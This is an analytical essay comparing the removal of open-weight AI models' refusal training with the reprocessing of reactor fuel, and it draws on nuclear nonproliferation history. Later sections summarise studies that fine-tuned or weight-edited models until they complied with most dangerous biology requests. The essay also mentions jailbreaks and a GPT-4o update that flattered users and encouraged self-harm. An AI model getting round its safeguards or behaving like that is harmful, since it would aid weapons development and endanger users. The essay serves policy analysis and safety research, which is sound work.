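# Removing AI safeguards by fine-tuning, compared with reprocessing reactor fuel

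## Spent fuel, released models and the comparison between them

Reprocessing is the chemical separation of plutonium and uranium from fuel that has been used in a nuclear reactor. Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished artificial intelligence (AI) model on a much smaller set of examples than was used to train it originally. The techniques themselves are unrelated, but each is a downstream step, meaning anything a recipient does with a shared product after receiving it, and each can make a useful and fairly harmless product dangerous. A country that buys a reactor to make electricity ends up with plutonium in its used fuel, and reprocessing can extract that plutonium for a bomb. A person who downloads an AI model usually gets a system that refuses dangerous requests, and fine-tuning can remove those refusals.

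For half a century, supplier states have discouraged reprocessing while continuing to sell reactors. If fine-tuning is similar enough to reprocessing, developers might also be able to keep sharing models while someone controls the one step that makes them dangerous. Judging how similar the two are requires some basic physics and machine learning.

### Plutonium as a by-product

Fresh fuel for an ordinary power reactor contains two kinds of uranium atom. By weight, 3 to 5 percent is uranium-235 and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, according to the US National Academies. Uranium-235 nuclei split easily, and each split releases energy, a few neutrons and usually two radioactive fragments called fission products. Some of the neutrons split more uranium-235, which keeps the reaction running. Uranium-238 nuclei absorb others and then turn into plutonium-239 through radioactive decay. Plutonium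 forms in any reactor that runs on this fuel, whether or not the operator wants it, and some of it also splits and adds to the reactor's output.

After several years, the fuel no longer yields power economically and the operator removes it. This spent fuel is highly radioactive. The Congressional Research Service's *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025) gives its composition as roughly 95 percent uranium, 1 percent plutonium and 4 percent fission products. *Properties of spent reactor fuel*, a page from the French physics institute IN2P3, gives similar figures, with about 10 kilograms of plutonium and 34 kilograms of fission products in a tonne of fuel removed after three years.

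Nobody can make a bomb from that plutonium while it stays in the fuel. It makes up one percent of the material, and the fission products around it give off so much heat and radiation that the fuel must cool in water for years and still needs heavy shielding afterwards. For these reasons, the Congressional Research Service rates the risk of proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons to new states) as relatively low for unseparated plutonium. Reprocessing separates the plutonium, which can then go into new reactor fuel or, in a state with the expertise and specialised facilities, into warheads. Scott Roecker of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a disarmament charity, told Scientific American that getting enough material is the most difficult step towards a weapon. A Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) article therefore names reprocessing and enrichment as the most sensitive stages of nuclear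 production. Enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, is a separate route to a bomb that does not involve spent fuel.

Generating electricity does not require reprocessing, but extracting plutonium from spent fuel for weapons does. According to Pochon (2026), in *Time for Nuclear Recycling?*, the world's reactors discharge about 10,500 tonnes of fuel a year, of which only about 15 percent is reprocessed. The rest is stored with its plutonium still inside. The United States alone had about 91,000 tonnes of spent fuel in storage at the end of 2022. If about 1 percent of that was plutonium, it held some 900 tonnes, compared with a world stock of 560 tonnes of separated plutonium, civil and military, at the same date.

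### Abilities and refusals in a language model

A language model is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns input text into output text. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has them can run the model or change it.

Training sets the weights. In the longest stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model over trillions of words and word fragments, many of them from the internet, and a program adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Learning grammar improves these predictions, and so does learning chemistry, programming or anything else the text is about. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge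 in pretraining, and that it is difficult to remove later.

A model straight out of pretraining continues whatever text it gets, and has no settled tendency to decline a request for help with a weapon. Developers add that tendency in the next stage, post-training. In refusal training, they give the model harmful requests and adjust its weights towards answers that decline them. Model safeguards are refusal training and the other measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra protections because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

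Fine-tuning continues a model's training, using more examples to make further small adjustments to the same weights. A hospital could fine-tune a model on clinical notes to make it better at summarising them. Refusal training is usually fine-tuning too, which is why anyone who has the weights can reverse it by the same means, training the model to comply with requests it used to refuse. Safeguard removal means altering a model so that it no longer refuses, and the resulting copy is called an altered model.

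Most users of the best-known models don't have the weights; they send text to the developer's servers and get text back. The developer can watch for misuse, filter what goes in and out, and repair or withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the old version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download. When they wrote, it was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not recall any of the copies. Users can also trivially switch off filters that ship with such a model.

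*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats access as a spectrum from company-internal systems to full release of weights, data and code. When weights are downloadable, more people can use the model, adapt it and run it on their own machines, but the developer can no longer monitor use or withdraw access. Much of the dispute over open-weight models comes from people who focus mainly on either the benefits of access or the developer's loss of control.

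### The bargain behind the IAEA

Although every reactor makes plutonium, suppliers have exported reactors under a bargain, a large part of which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) administers. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) summarises the mandate of the agency, which dates from 1957, as promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy and limiting its use for military purposes. The agency promotes nuclear power and the use of nuclear technology in medicine and agriculture. It also applies IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which it checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, under agreements with more than 180 countries. The agency cannot punish violations itself, but its inspectors report to its board, which can refer a state to the UN Security Council, and the Council can impose sanctions or take stronger measures.

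*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the core exchange in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. States without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and the states that have them promise to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with those that comply with IAEA safeguards. Access to the technology is therefore conditional, even after delivery. Such an exchange makes sense only if an inspector can tell peaceful use from military use in time to respond.

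Similar bargains have been proposed for AI. Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance*, looked to the IAEA's dual mandate for lessons, and Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would spread the benefits of AI and monitor compliance with its rules. Any such scheme for sharing models between states must specify what recipients may do with them afterwards.

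### The mapping

Set side by side, the two cases pair off as follows.

| Nuclear power | Open-weight AI |
|---|---|
| Supplied reactor and fuel | Released model |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | Dangerous ability behind refusals |
| Reprocessing | Safeguard removal |
| Separated plutonium | Altered model |

Adding a fifth row to pair IAEA safeguards with model safeguards would be a mistake, even though the word is the same. IAEA safeguards are people and instruments that monitor the recipient from outside. A model's refusals are built into the model, so their counterpart is the fission products in a spent fuel rod, whose radiation protects the plutonium whether or not an inspector visits. A downloaded model has this built-in barrier but no outside monitoring.

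The two cases also differ in timing. Fresh uranium fuel contains no plutonium, which builds up over years in the recipient's reactor, so the supplier has time to arrange inspections or insist on taking the fuel back. A model's weights already contain its abilities on the day of release. The owner of an altered model can also copy it without limit, whereas a tonne of spent fuel yields its ten kilograms of plutonium only once.

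This mapping has no established author. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They deal with arms races, inspection agencies, control of computer chips and the licensing of power stations, and Hatz describes none that pairs fine-tuning with reprocessing. The closest precursor is a short passage in Belfield about an imagined project in which the United States and its allies train a model and pass the weights to licensed organisations. Belfield argues that the licence-holders would need monitoring in case they copied the model or fine-tuned it in ways that gave it dangerous capabilities, just as power stations need monitoring in case someone diverts their fuel or plutonium. This differs from the mapping in two ways. Belfield's recipients are few and known by name, and fine-tuning gives their model a dangerous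 capability, whereas the mapping assumes that the model already had it.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares training a model to enriching uranium, a different stage of the fuel cycle from reprocessing, because both are long, difficult and expensive and an outsider could monitor either. It mentions plutonium only in a footnote. The paper also concedes that it can find "no obvious parallels in nuclear proliferation to the release of model weights". It argues that access to information about weapon design has often not been enough to produce a bomb, but public weights would let a person with moderate expertise skip the enormous computation that training requires.

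Supplied fuel may be part of the missing parallel, because it too gives someone the result of an expensive process they did not carry out. The correction does not remove the worry, though. Belfield puts the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about $41 million, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model of that class gets the result for free. Little besides the downstream step then separates the recipient from the dangerous use, so the risk depends heavily on how hard that step is.

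Critics of comparisons between AI and nuclear technology in general correctly object that AI is general-purpose, that it is software, and that private companies build it. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful where it fails, because finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself informative. That seems right, provided one knows exactly which part of the comparison fails.

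### The comparison as an argument

For that purpose the mapping needs restating as an argument with separate premises:

1. The shared product already holds the dangerous thing, in a form that the recipient cannot use as it stands.
2. A distinct step releases it.
3. That step is costly and visible.
4. Where a step is distinct, costly and visible, controlling it is enough to make the product safe to share.

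If all four hold for AI, developers can release models openly so long as someone controls safeguard removal.

The comparison assumes that a released model contains a dangerous ability locked behind safeguards. This assumption can fail in two ways, which point to opposite policies. First, the ability may be missing because the developer left the relevant material out of the training data. Fine-tuning that only removes refusals then has nothing to release, and the case for controlling it weakens. Second, the ability may be present but the safeguards weak. Casper and colleagues note that both open and closed models can give way to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past refusals. Controlling fine-tuning would not prevent these.

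How clearly reprocessing or fine-tuning can be separated from peaceful use depends on what else it is used for. Most reactor operators never reprocess fuel, but people often download open-weight models in order to adapt them, and fine-tuning is the usual way to do it. A rule against all fine-tuning would therefore forbid much of the peaceful use, while a rule against only safeguard removal would require someone to distinguish training runs that remove safeguards from those that don't.

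Cost and visibility are more clearly questions of fact. Pochon describes a reprocessing plant as complex, heavy and expensive, and its workers need a very high level of protection from radiation. The comparison also requires figures for the money, equipment and time needed to remove an AI model's safeguards by fine-tuning.

The last premise is about power more than technology. A state may take a costly and visible step anyway, as India did before its 1974 test of a device made with plutonium from its CIRUS reactor. Seeing the step is of limited use unless someone has the standing to object and the means to make the objection effective.

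Each premise needs its own test, but the nuclear half of the comparison has to be checked first. If control over reprocessing never really worked for reactors, there is nothing to apply to AI.

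## What made reprocessing a step that could be controlled

Control over reprocessing failed early, in India, and has had large exceptions ever since. It has also lasted for half a century, and several states have accepted it. Explaining this mixed record requires sharper terms than "distinct", "costly" and "visible". Governments have a realistic chance of controlling a downstream step when it passes five tests:

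1. The peaceful use can do without it.
2. The dangerous use cannot.
3. It needs a large or specialised plant.
4. Outsiders can detect it.
5. Few states or companies can supply what it needs.

A step that passes the first two tests is separable, meaning that banning it blocks the weapon but lets the power station keep running. The other three tests concern whether anyone could enforce the ban.

### Reprocessing against the tests

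Ordinary nuclear power stations can run without reprocessing, and most do. Some governments want the plutonium anyway, and France and Japan have built national fuel policies around reusing it. A country committed to breeder reactors, which run on plutonium and make more of it than they use, does need to reprocess. So reprocessing passes this test for the reactors that suppliers normally export, but it might not have if breeders had become the usual way to generate nuclear power, as many planners once expected.

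Reprocessing is necessary to make a bomb from spent fuel but not from enriched uranium. Banning reprocessing alone would therefore close only one of two routes to a bomb, which is why most of the rules governments have adopted also cover enrichment.

Commercial reprocessing plants are large and specialised. In 1978, American auditors considered the harder question of how small and crude a plant could be if its owner cared only about weapons.

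Detecting reprocessing can mean noticing that fuel is missing or finding the plant. Missing fuel is easier to notice, because spent fuel comes out of a reactor and IAEA inspectors keep count of it. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington research group, contrasts reactors with uranium enrichment centrifuges, which a state can hide at small sites or bury underground. Secret plants are harder to find, because under the standard IAEA safeguards agreement inspectors visit only sites where nuclear material is present. Discoveries in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s showed how much these inspections missed, and in 1997 governments finalised the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that lets inspectors follow up suspicions at undeclared sites. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require states to adopt an additional protocol, but 144 have ratified one.

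The number of suppliers changes over time. In the early 1960s India imported nuclear technology. By 1991 it was offering to sell Iran a research reactor, and it withdrew the offer only under American pressure, according to *India Nuclear Milestones*, a chronology by the Wisconsin Project, which tracks the spread of nuclear weapons. Any control that relies on there being few suppliers has to bring in new ones as they appear.

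### CIRUS and the 1974 test

India's first nuclear explosion used plutonium from CIRUS, a reactor that Canada supplied and that started up in 1960. The United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government documents, describes the controls in the Canadian agreement as minimal. They left India wide scope to extract plutonium for explosives from the spent fuel.

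In 1964 India began extracting plutonium from CIRUS fuel at Trombay, its main nuclear research centre. In 1968 it refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Canadian officials discovered that it might be developing a nuclear device. India insisted that it was free to use nuclear technology "for any peaceful purposes", which it said included explosions, but American officials regarded the plans as equivalent to developing a weapons capability. In May 1974 India set off a device underground at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, with a yield that analysts put at 8 to 12 kilotons. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Both superpowers had looked into using nuclear explosions for excavation and mining, so the phrase was less odd then than it sounds now.

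Canada's main problem seems to have been its lack of a clear right to stop India, rather than ignorance. India had been separating plutonium for ten years by then, and Canada had known for about six that a device might follow. But the promise did not settle what "peaceful" meant, and India seems to have needed nobody's permission to separate the plutonium. Reprocessing at Trombay was specialised, at least partly visible and necessary for the bomb, but this was of little use to Canada because it had not reserved the right to refuse.

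CIRUS is an imperfect precedent for power stations, however. It was a 40-megawatt research reactor that generated no electricity and, according to the Wisconsin Project's chronology, made weapons-grade plutonium from the start. Fuel that has spent years in a power reactor yields a mixture of plutonium isotopes that is less convenient for weapons, though still usable. The 1974 test is therefore good evidence of what a recipient can do with a supplied reactor and a separation plant, but not of a state making a bomb from commercial power station fuel, the possibility that most worried suppliers afterwards.

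### The suppliers' response

According to Schleede's *Fact Sheet* (1976), a White House draft prepared for a statement on nuclear policy by President Gerald Ford, the United States opened talks with the other main nuclear exporters in late 1974. All the suppliers began meeting in April 1975, and in January 1976 they reached an understanding on guidelines for exports of nuclear fuel, equipment and technology. Fourteen nations were due at the next meeting, in London that November.

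These meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member states. Its guidelines discourage sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Under a condition added in 2011, the buyer should have full IAEA safeguards and an Additional Protocol in force or, until it does, a suitable substitute such as a regional inspection system that the IAEA's board has approved. The guidelines are not binding, so they work only as long as members choose to follow them.

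Exporters could more easily defend stopping exports if they could show that reprocessing was unnecessary. Until 1976, though, American policy assumed that power companies would reprocess their spent fuel and put the uranium and plutonium back into reactors. That summer Ford ordered a review, which concluded, in Schleede's summary, that reprocessing was "not the only option" and that the decision could wait. From then on, reprocessing would go ahead only if the government could resolve doubts about its safety, its economics and whether inspectors could keep track of the plutonium. Non-proliferation would take priority over economic benefit where the two conflicted. The country then had 62 licensed nuclear power plants and another 175 planned or under construction, so the change affected a great deal of future fuel.

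The draft also included a bargain for other countries. Suppliers would withhold reprocessing and enrichment technology, and customers would give up plans to acquire it. In exchange, customers would get:

- an assured supply of enrichment services, and reprocessing as a service if it went ahead at all;
- an American offer to buy their spent fuel, or to swap it for fresh fuel of equal value;
- international storage for spent fuel and surplus plutonium, probably under the IAEA.

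At home, the government would encourage industry to expand its storage for spent fuel immediately, so that power companies wouldn't fear having to shut down reactors while they waited for decisions on reprocessing. It also promised a long-term waste repository by the mid-1980s. The repository never opened, which is one reason the United States has so much spent fuel in temporary storage. The country could do without reprocessing, but it still had to deal with the waste.

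Ford lost the election that November. His successor, Jimmy Carter, went further in April 1977 and deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely.

Congress then gave the policy legal force abroad in 1978 by tightening Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which sets the terms on which other countries can receive American reactors and fuel. A country must first sign a 123 agreement, and the Arms Control Association lists nine conditions that each agreement has to meet unless the president grants an exemption. The most important condition here is the consent right, which lets a supplier state approve or refuse reprocessing of fuel it supplied or fuel used in its reactors. A country that buys uranium elsewhere and uses it in an American reactor therefore still needs American permission to extract the plutonium.

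Other conditions support the consent right. The partner must keep the material under IAEA safeguards permanently and may not pass it to a third country without permission. If a partner without nuclear weapons sets off a nuclear device using the material, the United States can demand the return of everything it supplied, even if the partner calls the explosion peaceful.

Davenport (2025), in *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*, points out that a supplier's right to demand a reactor back would be hard to enforce and that the demand could come too late. The more practical threat is to stop selling fuel, and India is again the example. The United States agreed in 1963 to supply enriched fuel for a power station at Tarapur. When those supplies ended, France took over in 1982. France later stopped too, insisting that India first accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear facilities,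 and China's first shipment arrived in January 1995. Russia shipped fuel in 2001 over the objections of the United States and European members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, then announced in 2004 that the group's rules prevented it from sending more. Each supplier's refusal had some effect, but for two decades India could usually find another seller.

The pressure also did not stop India from reprocessing. India commissioned a plant for power-reactor fuel at Tarapur in 1982 and another plant at Kalpakkam in 1996, and it tested nuclear weapons openly in 1998. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated that India had about half a tonne of weapons-grade plutonium by September 2006, enough for 85 to 130 warheads.

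Two years later, the Nuclear Suppliers Group reversed its position on India and agreed to allow trade with the country's inspected civilian facilities. A new 123 agreement also gave India advance consent to reprocess, a standing approval that applies at a designated plant under IAEA safeguards, so India does not have to ask each time. India, whose test had started the effort to control reprocessing, thus obtained a permission that the United States would later refuse to South Korea, which had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had no nuclear weapons.

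### The four-to-six-month plant

All these controls are based on the assumption that a state would find it difficult to reprocess fuel without foreign help. In August 1977, a memorandum from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, cast doubt on that assumption. It contained a conceptual design for a simple plant and an estimate that a state could have one working in four to six months. The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the estimate in *Quick and Secret Construction of Plutonium Reprocessing Plants* (1978).

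The auditors considered separately whether states without nuclear weapons could build a plant, how quickly they could do it, and whether they could keep it secret. They found that many such states with commercial reactors had the technical ability to build one, or could acquire it, if there were no time limit. Opinions on speed diverged widely, and the auditors judged four to six months credible under some circumstances but not highly probable. They had limited access to information about secrecy. The agencies involved expected that developing and running a plant would carry a substantial risk of detection, but the auditors added that detection efforts were limited in scope.

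The findings weaken the claim that reprocessing needs a large plant. A power company needs a plant that can process many tonnes of fuel a year for decades, at a tolerable cost and without poisoning its workers. India's Kalpakkam plant, for example, had a planned capacity of 200 tonnes a year. A government that wants a few weapons quickly needs a much smaller plant. It would still need specialised equipment and skilled people, but the main obstacle seems to be the risk of being noticed during the months the work takes, rather than the size of the plant.

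GAO nevertheless concluded that the possibility of quick, secret plants was not a significant factor in deciding whether to allow reprocessing, since American policy aimed mainly to limit the spread of legitimate plants. This was reasonable, because a state with a lawful commercial plant can build up separated plutonium and an experienced workforce without breaking any rule. If it later decides to make weapons, it has already done the conspicuous part of the work. A state that has only spent fuel must first remove the fuel from storage, where inspectors count it, and then build and operate a plant. Keeping lawful plants rare preserves that delay, but it does not make a bomb impossible, and its value depends on whether other governments are ready to act on a warning of perhaps a few months.

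### Consent rights in South Korea and Saudi Arabia

South Korea agreed to forgo reprocessing in its 1972 agreement with the United States. It has since built a large nuclear industry, and its government now wants to reprocess, arguing that this would help manage the waste. When the two countries negotiated a new agreement in 2015, South Korea sought advance consent but did not get it, according to Kim's *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case for South Korean Uranium Enrichment*. Instead, the two countries set up a joint commission to consider, among other things, whether South Korea might reprocess.

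The American position changed in November 2025, when a White House fact sheet on a meeting between Presidents Donald Trump and Lee Jae-myung said the United States "supports the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. Davenport describes this as a departure from long-standing bipartisan policy, at a time when South Koreans were openly debating whether to acquire nuclear weapons. Less than a year earlier, the US Energy Department had put South Korea on a list of countries that pose a proliferation risk.

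The United States has expressed support for a process but has not yet given its consent, and the fact sheet made everything subject to the existing 123 agreement, under which South Korea still needs American approval. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* explains that the agreement restricts what South Korea may do with materials and technology that the United States supplied, but does not prohibit reprocessing as such. *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park, 2026) reported that formal negotiations on carrying out the summit's agreements opened on 2 June 2026. Revision of the 123 agreement was still under discussion in September, according to The Korea Times' *Vice FM meets US Stimson Center delegation to discuss alliance, Korean Peninsula issues* (2026).

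The agreement with Saudi Arabia, which the two energy ministers signed in July 2026, has caused more argument, mostly about enrichment. A joint two-year study could lead to an enrichment plant on Saudi soil. The reprocessing terms are more conventional. Saudi Arabia may not reprocess spent fuel without prior American approval, according to *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), a critical brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. This satisfies Section 123, but earlier American negotiators wanted Saudi Arabia to renounce reprocessing altogether, as the United Arab Emirates did in 2009.

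The agreement had not entered into force by 3 December 2026. The Trump administration sent it to Congress on 24 August for a review lasting 90 days of continuous session, after which it takes effect unless Congress blocks it. Senators secured a vote on it in early October (Israel National News, *Senate secures vote on Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026). *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, predicted on 3 December that the agreement would come into force later that month. Even then, cooperation may not begin at once, because Trump has said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel. In *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, Davenport (2026) thought this condition put the deal's future in doubt.

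Specialists disagree about how much the Saudi terms achieve. Nephew (2026), in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, argues that so much of the agreement requires American consent that the United States effectively has a veto over Saudi nuclear projects. FDD worries more that if the United States relaxes its standards, Russia and China could follow its example by abandoning their own restraint and offering enrichment and reprocessing to their partners. The Arms Control Association is also concerned about precedent, but notes that neither country has supplied Saudi Arabia with such technology so far, and that Russia's state nuclear company has a commercial reason not to, because it prefers to sell fuel for the life of a reactor.

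The veto Nephew describes seems real where American material and equipment are involved, but less certain elsewhere. Saudi Arabia has asked four companies to bid for its first two power reactors, one each from Russia, China, France and South Korea. The new agreement commits Saudi Arabia to using suppliers that both governments accept, but it is unclear how this affects the bids. If a foreign company built and fuelled a reactor without American parts, the consent right might not cover its spent fuel.

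Inspection is weaker too. Saudi Arabia has not adopted the Additional Protocol, and the substitute the two governments negotiated gives IAEA inspectors extra access only at sites where the governments cooperate, which would presumably not include a secret reprocessing plant. This is a distant worry for now, since Saudi Arabia has no power reactors and its one research reactor has no fuel, but the question of secrecy that GAO could not settle in 1978 remains open.

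American terms for reprocessing now vary a good deal from one partner to another:

| Partner | Reprocessing under its agreement with the United States |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Renounced permanently in 2009 |
| Saudi Arabia | Only with prior approval; agreement not in force by 3 December 2026 |
| South Korea | Only with prior approval; United States supportive since November 2025 |
| Japan | Approved in advance for its civilian programme |
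| India | Approved in advance in 2008, at a designated plant under IAEA safeguards |

The chemistry is much the same in all five countries, and technical risk alone hardly explains why India, which had tested nuclear weapons, was among the countries with standing approval while the Emirates had none. The countries differed in how far American governments trusted them and what those governments wanted from them.

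### Technical fact or political choice

Reprocessing was controllable partly for technical reasons. Plutonium can't be used in weapons while it remains in spent fuel, and the fuel is dangerous to handle. Reactors are also difficult to hide, so inspectors know where the fuel is to begin with. No government chose these conditions, but without them the suppliers who met in the 1970s would have found reprocessing much harder to control.

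Reprocessing could also be controlled because of policy choices. It seemed a normal stage of nuclear power until Ford's review treated it as optional. If the earlier plans had gone ahead, many countries might now have reprocessing plants as an ordinary part of their power industries, and an inspector who found one would learn little about its owner's intentions. There were few suppliers, partly because the technology was difficult and partly because those who had it agreed not to sell it. GAO found that many states could build a plant themselves, which suggests that the agreement mattered at least as much as the difficulty.

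Policy may deserve only part of the credit for limiting reprocessing. Reprocessing is expensive, and many power companies would probably have lost interest in it whatever Ford and Carter had said. But cost cannot be the whole explanation, because France and Japan went ahead and South Korea still wants to. It is also unclear how many weapons programmes the controls prevented. South Korea and Taiwan had both given up plans to acquire reprocessing plants by 1976, but both relied on the United States for their security and may have been responding to that more than to any rule about plutonium.

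Still, the history is moderately encouraging for anyone who wants to control a downstream step in AI. The step does not have to be narrow at first if suppliers can agree to keep it rare and give recipients something in return. But the nuclear suppliers began with material that no one could use in a weapon without a further step, and that inspectors could count before that step. An agreement among AI developers would need a similar starting point, and whether one exists depends first on what a released model already contains.

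## Whether the dangerous ability is already in the released model

The first premise is that a released model already has a dangerous ability, as spent fuel already contains plutonium. For a given model and a given danger, there are three possibilities:

- The ability is present but refused. The model has it but declines requests that call for it.
- The ability is absent. Removing the refusals produces a model that tries to help and fails.
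- The ability is absent or weak, but further training could add it.

A dangerous ability resembles plutonium in spent fuel only if the released model already has it but refuses to use it. A model without the ability is more like a reactor whose fuel never produced any plutonium. Adding the ability later is like making new plutonium, which takes materials and work that the supplier did not provide. The obstacles to adding it are the data, skill and computing power needed for the extra training, so any control on adding it would have to address those.

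Fine-tuning can undo a model's earlier safety training or make the model better at a harmful task, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Bengio and colleagues mention both among the things malicious users can do with open weights. To tell which has happened, an experimenter has to measure the model's knowledge separately from how often it refuses to answer.

### Measuring knowledge and willingness

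Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues did this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) for two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. The models ranged from half a billion to 405 billion weights.

To measure knowledge, the researchers used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless but cover subjects close to what a weapon-maker would need. Models rarely refuse them, and a refusal could not lower the score because the researchers counted the option to which a model gave the highest probability as its answer. To measure willingness, they used another language model to generate 1,111 openly dangerous questions, and an automated grader judged whether each reply complied. They multiplied accuracy by the rate of compliance to estimate what a malicious user could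 get out of the model. The safety gap is the difference between this estimate for the released model and for the altered one.

A hypothetical model answers 60 percent of the knowledge questions correctly. As released, it complies with 5 percent of dangerous requests, so its score is 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. After fine-tuning removes its safeguards, it complies with 95 percent, and its score is 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. The entire increase of 0.54 comes from greater compliance, because the model's knowledge is unchanged.

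The product is a rough estimate. It assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate overstates the danger if this is wrong. A direct test would need dangerous questions with expert answers. The researchers knew of no such test, and publishing one could be a security risk.

Guessing also inflates the scores. Each knowledge question has four options, so a model with no dangerous knowledge would still get about a quarter of them right and, with 95 percent compliance, score 0.24. The usual correction assumes that a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate *g*. Its accuracy is then *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, so *k* = (*a* − *g*)/(1 − *g*). For the invented model, with *a* = 0.60 and *g* = 0.25, *k* is 0.47, and the correction lowers its score after safeguard removal from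 0.57 to 0.44.

Even this may be too generous, because a model can often do better than blind guessing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option gets 46 percent of the biology questions right. If the invented model did this whenever it did not know the answer, it would know only 26 percent of the answers, and its score after safeguard removal would be 0.25.

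### What safeguard removal changed

The table gives biology results for the Llama-3 models before and after Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned them to comply with harmful requests. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

| Weights | Accuracy before / after | Compliance before / after | Product before / after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.02 / 0.58 | 0.01 / 0.33 | 0.32 |
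| 3 billion | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.03 / 0.70 | 0.02 / 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.00 / 0.73 | 0.00 / 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.78 | 0.15 / 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.03 / 0.80 | 0.03 / 0.68 | 0.65 |

Accuracy hardly changes in any row. Any knowledge these models have of the subject was already present at release, and refusal training had suppressed its use without removing it. This is the best evidence for the first premise, at least for knowledge that multiple-choice questions can test.

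Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow. It doubles from the smallest Llama to the largest, partly because the larger model knows more and partly because it complies more often once altered. But the 70-billion-parameter model has a smaller gap than the 8-billion one, because it already complied with 18 percent of the dangerous requests as released, so removing its refusals changed less. The smallest Qwen model is an extreme case, complying with 74 percent of dangerous biology requests before anyone altered it. A small gap can therefore mean either that a model knows little or that its safeguards were already poor, so the score after safeguard removal is the better guide to danger.

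Correcting for guesswork makes the trend steeper, because guessing raises the scores of small models most. If every model guessed by picking the longest option, the share of questions answered correctly without guessing would rise from 0.20 for the smallest Llama to 0.72 for the largest. Scores after safeguard removal would then rise nearly fivefold between these two models, from 0.12 to 0.58. This probably overcorrects, but it suggests that the study understates how much more ability there is to unlock in the largest models.

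Fine-tuning typically lowered the models' scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. A second method, which edits the weights without any training, avoided nearly all of this loss. The 8-billion-parameter Llama edited this way complied with 98 percent of dangerous biology requests, while its trivia score went from 0.93 to 0.92. Refusals in these models seem to be nearly independent of everything else the models can do.

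These results have two main limits. First, the models had ordinary refusal training and no special protection against alteration. Second, helping someone through a weapons project takes practical judgement about what to do when an experiment fails, as well as knowledge of facts about pathogens.

### Trying to add ability to gpt-oss

OpenAI tested more demanding skills before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger version as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars for computing, who could not train such a model from scratch but could do extensive further training.

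The researchers worked in two stages, which correspond to unlocking and adding. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general benchmarks held up. Then they trained it on specialist tasks in biology, where it could use a web browser, and on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles in cybersecurity. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely.

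Biology scores rose substantially on many tests. The largest gain came on a set of long written questions about biological threats, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer and the altered model scored higher than human experts. The released model seldom refused to find errors in laboratory procedures, and on that task the altered model stayed below the experts even after training aimed at that weakness. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and to the browser. Much of the information came from the web and was never in the weights, so the browser's contribution is neither unlocking nor adding in the sense used above.

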